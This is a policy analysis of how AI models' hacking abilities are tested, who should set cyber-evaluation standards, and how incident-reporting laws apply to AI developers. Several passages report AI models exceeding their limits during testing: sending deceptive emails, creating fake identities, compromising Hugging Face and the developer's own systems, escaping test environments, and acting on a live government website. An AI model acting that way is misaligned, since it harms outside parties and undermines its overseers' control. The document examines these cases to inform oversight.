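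Weak prompting and small budgets can make a model look safer than it is. Zorz reports that the institute thought a better scaffold, more money or a human guiding the model could have improved its December results. A developer testing its own model before release has an incentive to settle for a mediocre scaffold, because it makes the model look safer. Outsiders can judge a low score only if the developer also publishes the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts.

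### Missing defenders and missing pumps

A test without defenders leaves out a well-staffed operator's main protection. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team that long to notice something odd and disconnect a machine. A bank with people on watch day and night might well have done so, particularly if the model was noisy because nothing in the test discouraged noise. A small hospital would have less chance, since the fastest run could easily start and finish overnight while its office was closed.

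In April the institute said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. Zero Energy supplied only part of this, through its automated security software. A useful next test would run the same attack with no staff, then with one technician working office hours, then with a full security team. Operators could compare the results to see how much protection they gain by hiring people, which they can't learn from a success rate on an unstaffed network.

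Even fewer tests measure what models can do for defenders. Only one in Epoch AI's collection, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, focuses explicitly on defence. The model reads threat intelligence reports and writes rules that detect the described attacks in a computer's records. Small operators often can't do this themselves, so a good score might be more useful to a waterworks than another measure of how well a model attacks.

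Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents show that models can get into real systems without the original research they needed on Zero Energy. Criminals seem to work in a similar way. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the weaknesses behind it were all familiar ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

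For critical sectors, the largest gap in testing is operational technology. Cooling Tower is the only one of the UK institute's ranges described here that covers it. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computer part, so its attempt did not test whether it could tamper with machinery. The newer version's three successes are more informative, but they all come from one simulated plant.

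A realistic industrial range takes a lot of equipment. SANS, a security training organisation, supplied 69 physical industrial devices and 99 virtual machines for a 2026 exercise in which human teams defended a simulated power system. If one team's generator failed, the power shortage spread to its neighbours. A range built only from software might miss such effects, or let a model "break" a pump that a mechanical safety valve would have protected in a real plant.

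A range for small water utilities could be much simpler. It would need a few common controllers, one exposed modem, a real pump and tank, and an operator who can switch to manual control. The tester could then check whether the model changed a controller's program, whether the operator noticed, and whether the water kept flowing.

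## Who should set the standard for cyber evaluations?

On 20 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI can attack or defend computer systems. GAO staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people from government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day expert meeting, but did not test any models. The study is therefore good evidence that specialists have not agreed on how to judge AI models, but it can't show whose criteria are best.

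Several sets of criteria exist, and they differ in what they measure, who runs the tests, what happens after a worrying result and how much the public learns.

### Developers' own thresholds

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. OpenAI's September description of Astra closely matches the definition of Critical.

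The wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. In February 2026 it treated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definite proof that the model had reached the threshold. That was a sensible precaution, but the same wording would let a company under commercial pressure wait for proof.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its main threshold at the point where a model would help attackers enough to add severe harm. The company also sets an earlier alert level to give itself time to prepare before a model crosses that threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level in 2025. Operators care most about harm, but to estimate it, Google has to guess how many attackers would use the model and how well their victims would defend themselves, neither of which a cyber range can measure.

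The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no fixed threshold for hacking ability. They listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and suggested that Anthropic might limit who could use a model that was very good at them. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing the model's abilities and the lack of good enough safeguards rather than a crossed threshold.

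Suppose a new model always completes The Last Ones, the UK's easier company network, but always fails on the harder Zero Energy. OpenAI would have to decide whether a network with no defenders counts as reasonably well protected. Google would have to estimate the harm, and Anthropic would have to judge the model as a whole. Even if all three answered honestly, a hospital could have no way to compare their answers.

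The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is trying to bring these approaches closer together. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* sets out the aim of shared evaluations and common approaches to thresholds, and on 13 February 2026 the Forum published guidance called *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. Because the Forum depends on its members' support, it can encourage them to use the same thresholds but is poorly placed to impose them.

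### Civilian testers in the United States and Britain

The main civilian tester in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also publishes voluntary guidance. A January 2025 draft on the misuse of AI models covers hacking, and a January 2026 draft explains how to run automated tests and report the results. Neither sets a score at which a model counts as dangerous.

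CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so it can measure what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

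The public has seen little of this work. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. CAISI did publish some studies of its own, including one in September 2025 that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on tasks that included hacking. In June 2026, reports emerged that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote about these reports to two White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names Cairncross among those who gave the instruction.

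Britain's AI Security Institute is much more open. It has published the success rates of the models it tested on Zero Energy, along with the test's cost, its weaknesses and the router mistake that made it easier. But no score automatically triggers any action. The institute can tell the public that a model is a capable attacker, and the developer then decides what to do.

The institute has also been open about its own accidents. In July 2026 it gave models internet access and turned off important safeguards for a set of hacking tests. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute is now building stricter network controls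 and real-time monitoring. Whoever sets the standard for cyber evaluations, it should include rules for containing the model.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show they are meeting those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

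"Cyber offence" is one of four risks that every signatory to the code must assess. The code defines it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model could enable such attacks by making hacking much easier for beginners or by making experts' attacks much more damaging.

The developer tests the model and usually has to bring in independent evaluators too. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer then reports to the European Commission's AI Office, normally before release, and publishes a summary if needed to reduce the risk.

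Of these standards, only the code is backed by a law that allows fines, but it doesn't set a common threshold either. Each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, although it must explain its choices to the AI Office. Two companies could therefore follow the code and still reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

### The classified benchmark in section 3

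Under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials. In the order, President Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark within 60 days, along with the threshold above which a model qualifies.

A developer that thinks its next model might qualify can ask the government to check. If it qualifies, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as a power company or a maker of hospital software. The developer and the government choose these partners together. In the Federal Register text, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer than the 30 days that news reports usually mention. The developer can decline to take part at any stage.

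Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 12 such runs would take about three weeks one after another, or about two days side by side. But if the model did something unexpected, the agencies might need longer to build a new test for that behavior.

The table compares the section 3 process with the other standards.

| Standard | What it measures | Who tests | What a result triggers | What the public sees |
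|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's thresholds | Automation of attacks on protected systems | OpenAI and outside testers it chooses | Safeguards before release, or during development at the higher level | The thresholds and selected results |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Extra harm attackers could do | Google DeepMind and outside testers it chooses | An early alert, then stronger safeguards | The threshold and summaries |
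| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Ability to improve or automate destructive attacks | Anthropic and outside testers it chooses | A judgement by the company, which may restrict access | The policy and selected results |
| CAISI agreements | Abilities that affect national security | CAISI and other agencies | Feedback to the developer | Very little |
| UK AI Security Institute | Success on puzzles and cyber ranges | The institute | Nothing automatic | Scores, costs and test conditions |
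| EU code of practice | Risk of large-scale attacks | The developer, usually with independent evaluators | A report to the AI Office, and safeguards if the risk is too high | A summary in some cases |
| Section 3 of the June order | Advanced cyber abilities | The NSA and other agencies | The covered label and an invitation to give early access | Nothing |

The White House finished the section 3 framework by its August deadline but has not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". While the government reviews a model, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

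The framework leaves out open-weight models, even though nobody can withdraw one after its release. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The NSA doesn't need a developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model after release, since it can download the model, as CAISI could with DeepSeek's. But the agency would lose the early access that could give operators time to prepare.

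It is also unclear which companies take part. In August, DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which had joined (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the companies' names and the legal basis for the process (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

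### Is this licensing in practice?

The government began restricting models before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. They returned on 1 July. The classified benchmark was not due until August, so the department probably did not base the export controls on a section 3 threshold.

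On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

Critics on both left and right call this licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that what happened to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. In it, Adam Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have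 been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president holding this power without published rules or court review.

The administration can point to the order, which states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence. The legal site Just Security argues that the president could not have created one without a statute. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun deciding who got access, but also that a White House official told CNBC the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

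The critics have the better argument about June and July. Anthropic could not offer its models to the public until the government relented, and OpenAI waited for the government's approval. Both companies faced something close to a licensing requirement, but without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that usually come with one. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of releases since August, because the framework is secret and companies may now be volunteering for their own reasons.

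### Why developers might set the standard

A developer can test a model while training it, months before anyone else sees it. Its engineers also know which scaffold brings out the model's best performance and can change a test within days when it becomes too easy. Governments rarely revise rules that quickly. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that standards should emerge from practitioners' experience. It concedes that this is slower and messier than licensing, but says such standards adapt better and are less likely to protect large companies from new competitors.

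The main objection to letting developers set the standard is that they profit from releasing the models they judge. A developer can use a weak scaffold, stop a test early or interpret its own threshold generously. Even an honest company may hesitate to restrict a model when a competitor with a looser threshold is about to release a similar one.

Supporters can reply that developers already publish results and let outsiders test their models, so a company that understated a danger would risk embarrassment. Anthropic also held back Mythos Preview at some commercial cost, though no law required it to. These are good reasons to trust developers with the first round of testing, but weaker reasons to let them make the final decision, because outsiders often test only what the company allows, and the next company may be less cautious than Anthropic was.

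### Why the government might keep its test secret

The NSA knows how foreign hackers work and which systems they are studying. It could test whether a model can carry out an attack that no company has seen, on the kind of controller whose manuals those hackers have been collecting. Publishing the test would reveal to those hackers what the United States knows and might give them a working method.

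Secret test questions also stay useful for longer, because a model is much less likely to have memorised a test kept on a classified network.

The drawback is that outsiders can't find the agency's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the choice of an intelligence agency and argues that the system's secrecy undermines public trust in the United States and abroad. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June withdrawal was more about punishing Anthropic in a long-running feud with the administration than reacting to a dangerous model. A published summary of the evidence could have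 helped confirm or refute that suspicion.

The NSA's own hacking of foreign targets is a problem here, as it is in Gold Eagle. A model that is very good at hacking is a danger to American hospitals but also useful to the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The order requires limits on how agencies use the models they receive for testing, but outsiders can't see them.

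Secrecy can also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to a selected group that generally excluded smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. A small company can't plan a release around a threshold it isn't allowed to know. It might also lose customers who prefer government-reviewed models, though it avoids a month's delay if the framework doesn't cover its model.

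Supporters answer that a voluntary scheme working now is better than a mandatory one that arrives years late, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). That is a fair reason to start quickly, but it doesn't justify keeping the definitions and procedures secret. The NSA could do something similar to an exam board, which keeps its questions confidential but publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals process.

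The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the agency's work without publishing the test. Federally funded research centres, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute or those run by MITRE, would assess the models, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. However, the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, sponsors several of them. The centres could catch technical errors, but Congress or a civilian agency would be better placed to notice political favouritism.

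### Why the standard might be public

An open standard would let a hospital compare models from different developers. It would also let researchers find faulty tests, as Epoch AI did when it discovered vague questions in CyberGym. Small developers would know in advance what requirements they had to meet. European and British testers could use the same definitions as American ones, so companies would not have to repeat similar work for each government.

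A detailed public standard could help attackers. If a report showed that one model was much better than others at attacking pump controllers, criminals would know which model to steal or jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum has experts review its cyber publications for this reason. Models also improve within months, so a public standard may go out of date while a committee is still discussing it.

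Testers can avoid most of this by separating the method from the test. The AI Security Institute described Zero Energy's defences, the models' success rates and the main limitations without publishing a route through the network. Other testers could report the same facts in the same order, including the number of attempts, the budget, the scaffold and whether anyone was defending the network. They could replace individual tests often and keep largely the same reporting format.

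A public reporting format, with secret test questions where necessary, seems a better starting point than choosing one organisation to do everything. Developers could run the first tests and the NSA could keep its classified tests, but an outside assessor would check the results and publish a short summary. People would still disagree about who can stop a release, which a testing standard can't settle.

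The choice of trusted partners needs public criteria too. Conner warns that without them, an administration could give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refuse the other's. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. These could, for example, favour a company that maintains the software in thousands of hospitals over a larger company that protects only itself.

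### How operators could use the results

Suppose an NSA test shows that an unreleased model can take over a common type of pump controller without human help. CISA could ask WaterISAC to tell utilities that this ability may become widely available within two months, and that they should take such controllers off the internet now. The warning wouldn't need to name the model or describe the attack.

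Section 3 of the order lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" but doesn't mention operators. Some operators may receive warnings early because they are trusted partners, but a village waterworks is unlikely to be one. The administration could fix this by adding ISACs to the groups that can receive assessments and agreeing with developers beforehand on what a warning may reveal about an unreleased product.

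It would also need a rule for when to notify operators. If they got a notice about every new model, they would soon stop reading them. It would be better to send one only when a model can do something no public model could do before, against equipment that operators actually use, and operators can act on the warning. A false alarm would do them little harm, because taking a controller off the internet is worthwhile even if the model's release slips by six months.

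Published results can help operators plan even without a warning. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would fit into one night, so a hospital with no IT staff on duty overnight could reasonably plan for an attacker who gets in after the staff leave and controls the network before they return. The hospital might pay for an overnight monitoring service or let software disconnect a suspicious office computer automatically. That run used a single simulated network, so the hospital should treat it as a scenario to rehearse rather than a forecast.

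Buying defensive AI tools is harder because most of the standards in the table measure a model's ability to attack, and a model that breaks into networks easily may still be poor at detecting intrusions. GAO found that AI security tools are difficult to test and that defenders have too little data and guidance on using them. Its 16 policy options include expanding the environments available for testing, checking a tool's output before and during use, and judging whether the tool adds enough value.

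For example, WaterISAC could run two monitoring products on the same recorded network traffic, with 20 attacks hidden in it. Suppose the first product catches 18 attacks but raises 50 false alarms a day, while the second catches 15 and raises two. At 15 minutes per alarm, staff would spend 12.5 hours a day checking the first product's false alarms and half an hour checking the second's. A bank with staff on duty around the clock might choose the first, but a utility with one technician should choose the second, because the technician would have to ignore most of the first product's alarms and could easily miss a real attack. Every member could use the results, which would be much cheaper than having each utility run its own test.

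GAO also suggests requiring a person to approve AI actions with serious consequences. Waiting for approval can delay the response to an overnight attack, but a hospital can set different rules for different machines. Software might disconnect an office laptop on its own but need approval from a nurse or engineer to disconnect a scanner.

Another of GAO's options is to keep a fallback, such as simple rule-based software or a manual procedure, in case an AI tool fails or is unavailable. Before buying, an operator should ask the seller to switch off the AI model during a trial and show what still works.

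## Should reporting be voluntary or required?

Testing can show what a model could do to a hospital's network, but the public learns what attackers and models have done only if someone reports it. Much of this reporting is still voluntary in the United States. The European Union and California require some of it, and New York will too from January 2027.

Supporters of mandatory reporting think companies hide what embarrasses them, and the recent conduct of AI developers is good evidence for this. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. The disclosures often came weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. Mandatory reporting also protects honest companies. If one bank reports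 an attack and its competitors don't report theirs, customers may wrongly conclude that the honest bank is the least secure.

Supporters of voluntary sharing reply that a legal duty changes what companies share and when. An engineer who wants to help other hospitals will describe an attack while it is still going on, but a lawyer who has to satisfy a regulator may wait until the deadline and leave out anything that could be used in a lawsuit. Reporting also takes staff time when a victim has the least to spare. If a rural hospital has only two technicians, one of them has to stop restoring patient records to fill out a government form. At a government workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

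### Six laws compared

The first three laws in the table apply to operators and to the makers of software and equipment. The last three apply to AI developers.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Protection | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incident-reporting law of 2022 (CIRCIA) | Operators that meet criteria in CISA's rule | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Exempt from public records, with limits on use by courts and regulators | No, the final rule was under White House review in November |
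| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in important sectors | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report in a month | National response team or authority | Reporting doesn't itself increase liability | Yes, through national laws, which some countries adopted late |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products | A flaw that attackers are using, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA | Reporting doesn't itself increase liability | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
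| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if lives are in danger | Exempt from public records | Yes, since January 2026 |
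| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Confidentiality similar to California's | From January 2027 |

A European hospital has 24 hours to give its first warning of a cyberattack, while an AI developer in California normally has 15 days to report an incident. The hospital's deadline is short because its attackers may already be inside another hospital. A model that has escaped from a test can also reach another victim overnight, so the longer deadline is hard to justify when a developer knows its model has attacked someone.

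### The American law for operators

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), Congress was responding to concerns raised by attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company that shut down its main pipeline in 2021 after hackers got into its computers. Before CIRCIA passed, the government had relied on victims to report attacks voluntarily.

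More than four years later, the reporting requirement still hasn't taken effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. That review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though some operators must report to other regulators.

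The government has not published the final rule, so operators can't be sure who will have to report. Under the 2024 proposal, water systems serving more than 3,300 people would have to report, as would hospitals with at least 100 beds and many small rural hospitals. Smaller water systems would usually be exempt, which spares the operators with the fewest staff. But the summer's attackers targeted water utilities of all sizes, so CISA would still depend on voluntary reports to learn about attacks on the smallest.

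CIRCIA makes reporting legally safer for an operator than staying silent. An operator's report can't be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit, and regulators generally can't punish the operator on the basis of the report alone. If the operator doesn't report, CISA can issue a subpoena, and the government may use what it obtains to bring a case.

The industry's strongest complaint is that reporting duties overlap. Suppose criminals lock a hospital's computers and steal patients' records. Under CIRCIA, the hospital would have 72 hours to tell CISA about the attack and 24 hours to report any ransom it paid. It already has up to 60 days to tell the Department of Health and Human Services about a large theft of patient data, and state laws may require further notices. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, notes that each federal agency may have its own deadline and its own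 definition of an incident.

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) describes similar complaints from a panel of seven industry representatives, who said that differences in deadlines, thresholds and required detail made reporting difficult. A panel of seven can't show how many hours these duties take from fighting an attack, and its members' industries would benefit from lighter rules. But the panel also thought the expected CISA rule could help streamline the others, so it was not simply asking for fewer duties.

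Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CIRCIA lets a report to another agency count if it contains substantially similar information and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. The effect of this provision therefore depends largely on how many agencies sign such agreements. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists duplicate reporting among the issues companies may still want to raise with the White House.

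CISA has meanwhile improved its voluntary reporting form, which since November has asked about attackers' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. If two waterworks describe the same method in the same words, an analyst can more easily see that one group may have attacked both.

### What Europe requires

Europe's NIS2 Directive splits each report into stages, which partly avoids the problem of late reports shaped by lawyers. Within 24 hours, a water company only has to give an early warning saying whether it suspects a crime and whether the incident could affect other countries. It has 72 hours to give a first assessment and a month to explain the cause.

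The authority also has a duty to reply to the victim, within 24 hours where possible, and to offer advice if asked. A small operator may find this help more valuable than legal protection, as long as the authority has enough staff to provide it.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting rules for products sold in Europe. The maker of a pump controller, for example, must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in the controller, and must also tell affected users. The duty covers products already on the market, which matters because utilities keep some equipment for decades. An American utility with the same controller has no right to this notice, but it may benefit if the maker warns all its customers at once.

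The AI Act's reporting duty depends mainly on harm. A serious incident includes a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the voluntary code of practice, a developer has two days to report such a disruption and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines are much clearer than "without undue delay", but a developer may struggle to tell when they apply. If criminals use a chatbot to plan an attack on a power company and cause a blackout, the developer may not learn for months that its model was involved.

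### California and New York

California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model and the other after a developer loses control of one. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Fourth, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if no harm results, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

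These thresholds are very high from an operator's point of view. A model could help criminals close a county hospital's emergency department for a day without meeting any of them. New York's law will shorten the normal deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but it defines an incident similarly, so it will leave much the same gap.

### The July 2026 incident

During the July test in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). Both companies described the incident publicly, but neither Reuters nor EconoTimes says when OpenAI told Hugging Face or any government agency, so it is unclear from their accounts whether OpenAI warned the company quickly.

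The reporting laws fit the incident poorly. CIRCIA would not have applied because its rule was unfinished. If the rule had been in force, the companies whose systems were compromised would have had to report, provided it covered them. OpenAI could have been one of those companies, but it would have reported as a victim of its own models rather than as the source of an attack on someone else.

California's law was in force, but the accounts mention no deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. OpenAI might have had to report under the fourth category if the models had deceived it, but its lawyers could have argued that the models had only done what the test asked, in the wrong place. Even if the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report to the state, and that law would not have required it to warn Hugging Face. New York's law had not taken effect.

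Europe's rules come closer to requiring a report of the attack. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. That deadline could well have covered the attack, although OpenAI might have questioned whether the duty extended to models it was still testing. The AI Office could not yet impose fines in July. NIS2 might have required Hugging Face to give a warning within 24 hours if it counted as a covered digital service in Europe. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began two months too late to apply.

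A voluntary American document describes this kind of event best. In mid-October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the document covers significant, uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The document also recommends that developers preserve logs, find the cause and report near misses. Lawmakers who want to close the gap could borrow its definition and add a duty to warn the victim.

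### The federal task force

The Trump administration began by asking AI companies to cooperate. In September it announced an accord with them, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The administration also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

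The task force soon took a harder line. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The task force then told developers to report and fix such incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over these companies. The task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the warning isn't a law, and the leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first formal meeting on 15 October. They assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system for developers. The group's 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

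At the 12 November meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to encourage operators to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reuters gives banking, energy and emergency services as examples of critical sectors. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent, reports that officials also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months, though it gets the date of the meeting wrong.

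The meeting produced no rule or new legal protection. The accounts don't mention an agreed definition of an incident, a reporting deadline, a penalty for failing to report, or a date for another meeting or decision.

The White House's 7 December memo to regulators took up the idea of limiting liability. Agencies are to spend 12 months encouraging companies to report incidents they have no duty to disclose, and to propose changes to rules that make reporting risky. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026). The memo can influence how agencies use their own powers, but it can't stop a hospital's patients from suing. Only legislation, such as the 2015 sharing law, can offer that kind of protection.

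Penalties for hiding incidents can work well alongside protections for reporting them, but companies need to know which to expect. A developer that discovers a two-month-old incident admits a delay by reporting it. If it can't tell whether it will be protected or punished, its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. The task force could solve this by counting the deadline from the day of discovery and penalizing only companies that knew about an incident and didn't report it.

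CISA has no seat on the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said this could hamper its work with operators. A new reporting system for developers will help water utilities only if someone passes the relevant reports on to them, and CISA already has the contacts to do that.

### Congress and the Paris Call

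Three bills in Congress would replace some of these improvised arrangements with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them mainly on testing and on the government's power to block dangerous models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would be an obvious place to send incident reports.

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they might notice an incident before the developer chose to report it. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. This liability would have given Hugging Face a clearer claim against OpenAI, but it would also give developers a reason to describe such incidents as vaguely as possible. If Congress adopts the liability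 rule, it should also limit how courts can use reports that developers file promptly, as CIRCIA does for operators.

None of the bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is voluntary. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November 2026 and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, it sets no deadlines, so a signatory could wait a month to share an alert without missing a deadline. The promise could still help if one company warned another about an escaped model within hours.

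### Do duties produce better reports?

There is little direct evidence on how requiring reports affects what operators or AI developers report. The American requirement for operators hasn't taken effect, and the laws for AI developers are new. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, which may give the first useful count. But a low count could mean that incidents are rare, that companies are hiding them, or that the definition is too narrow.

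Requiring reports probably increases their number, since some companies that would otherwise stay silent will not risk a fine. But more reports don't automatically help. If CISA received 25,000 a year and an analyst spent half an hour reading each one, that would take 12,500 hours, or about seven full-time jobs, which CISA could manage. Investigating the serious cases and warning other operators would take many more people.

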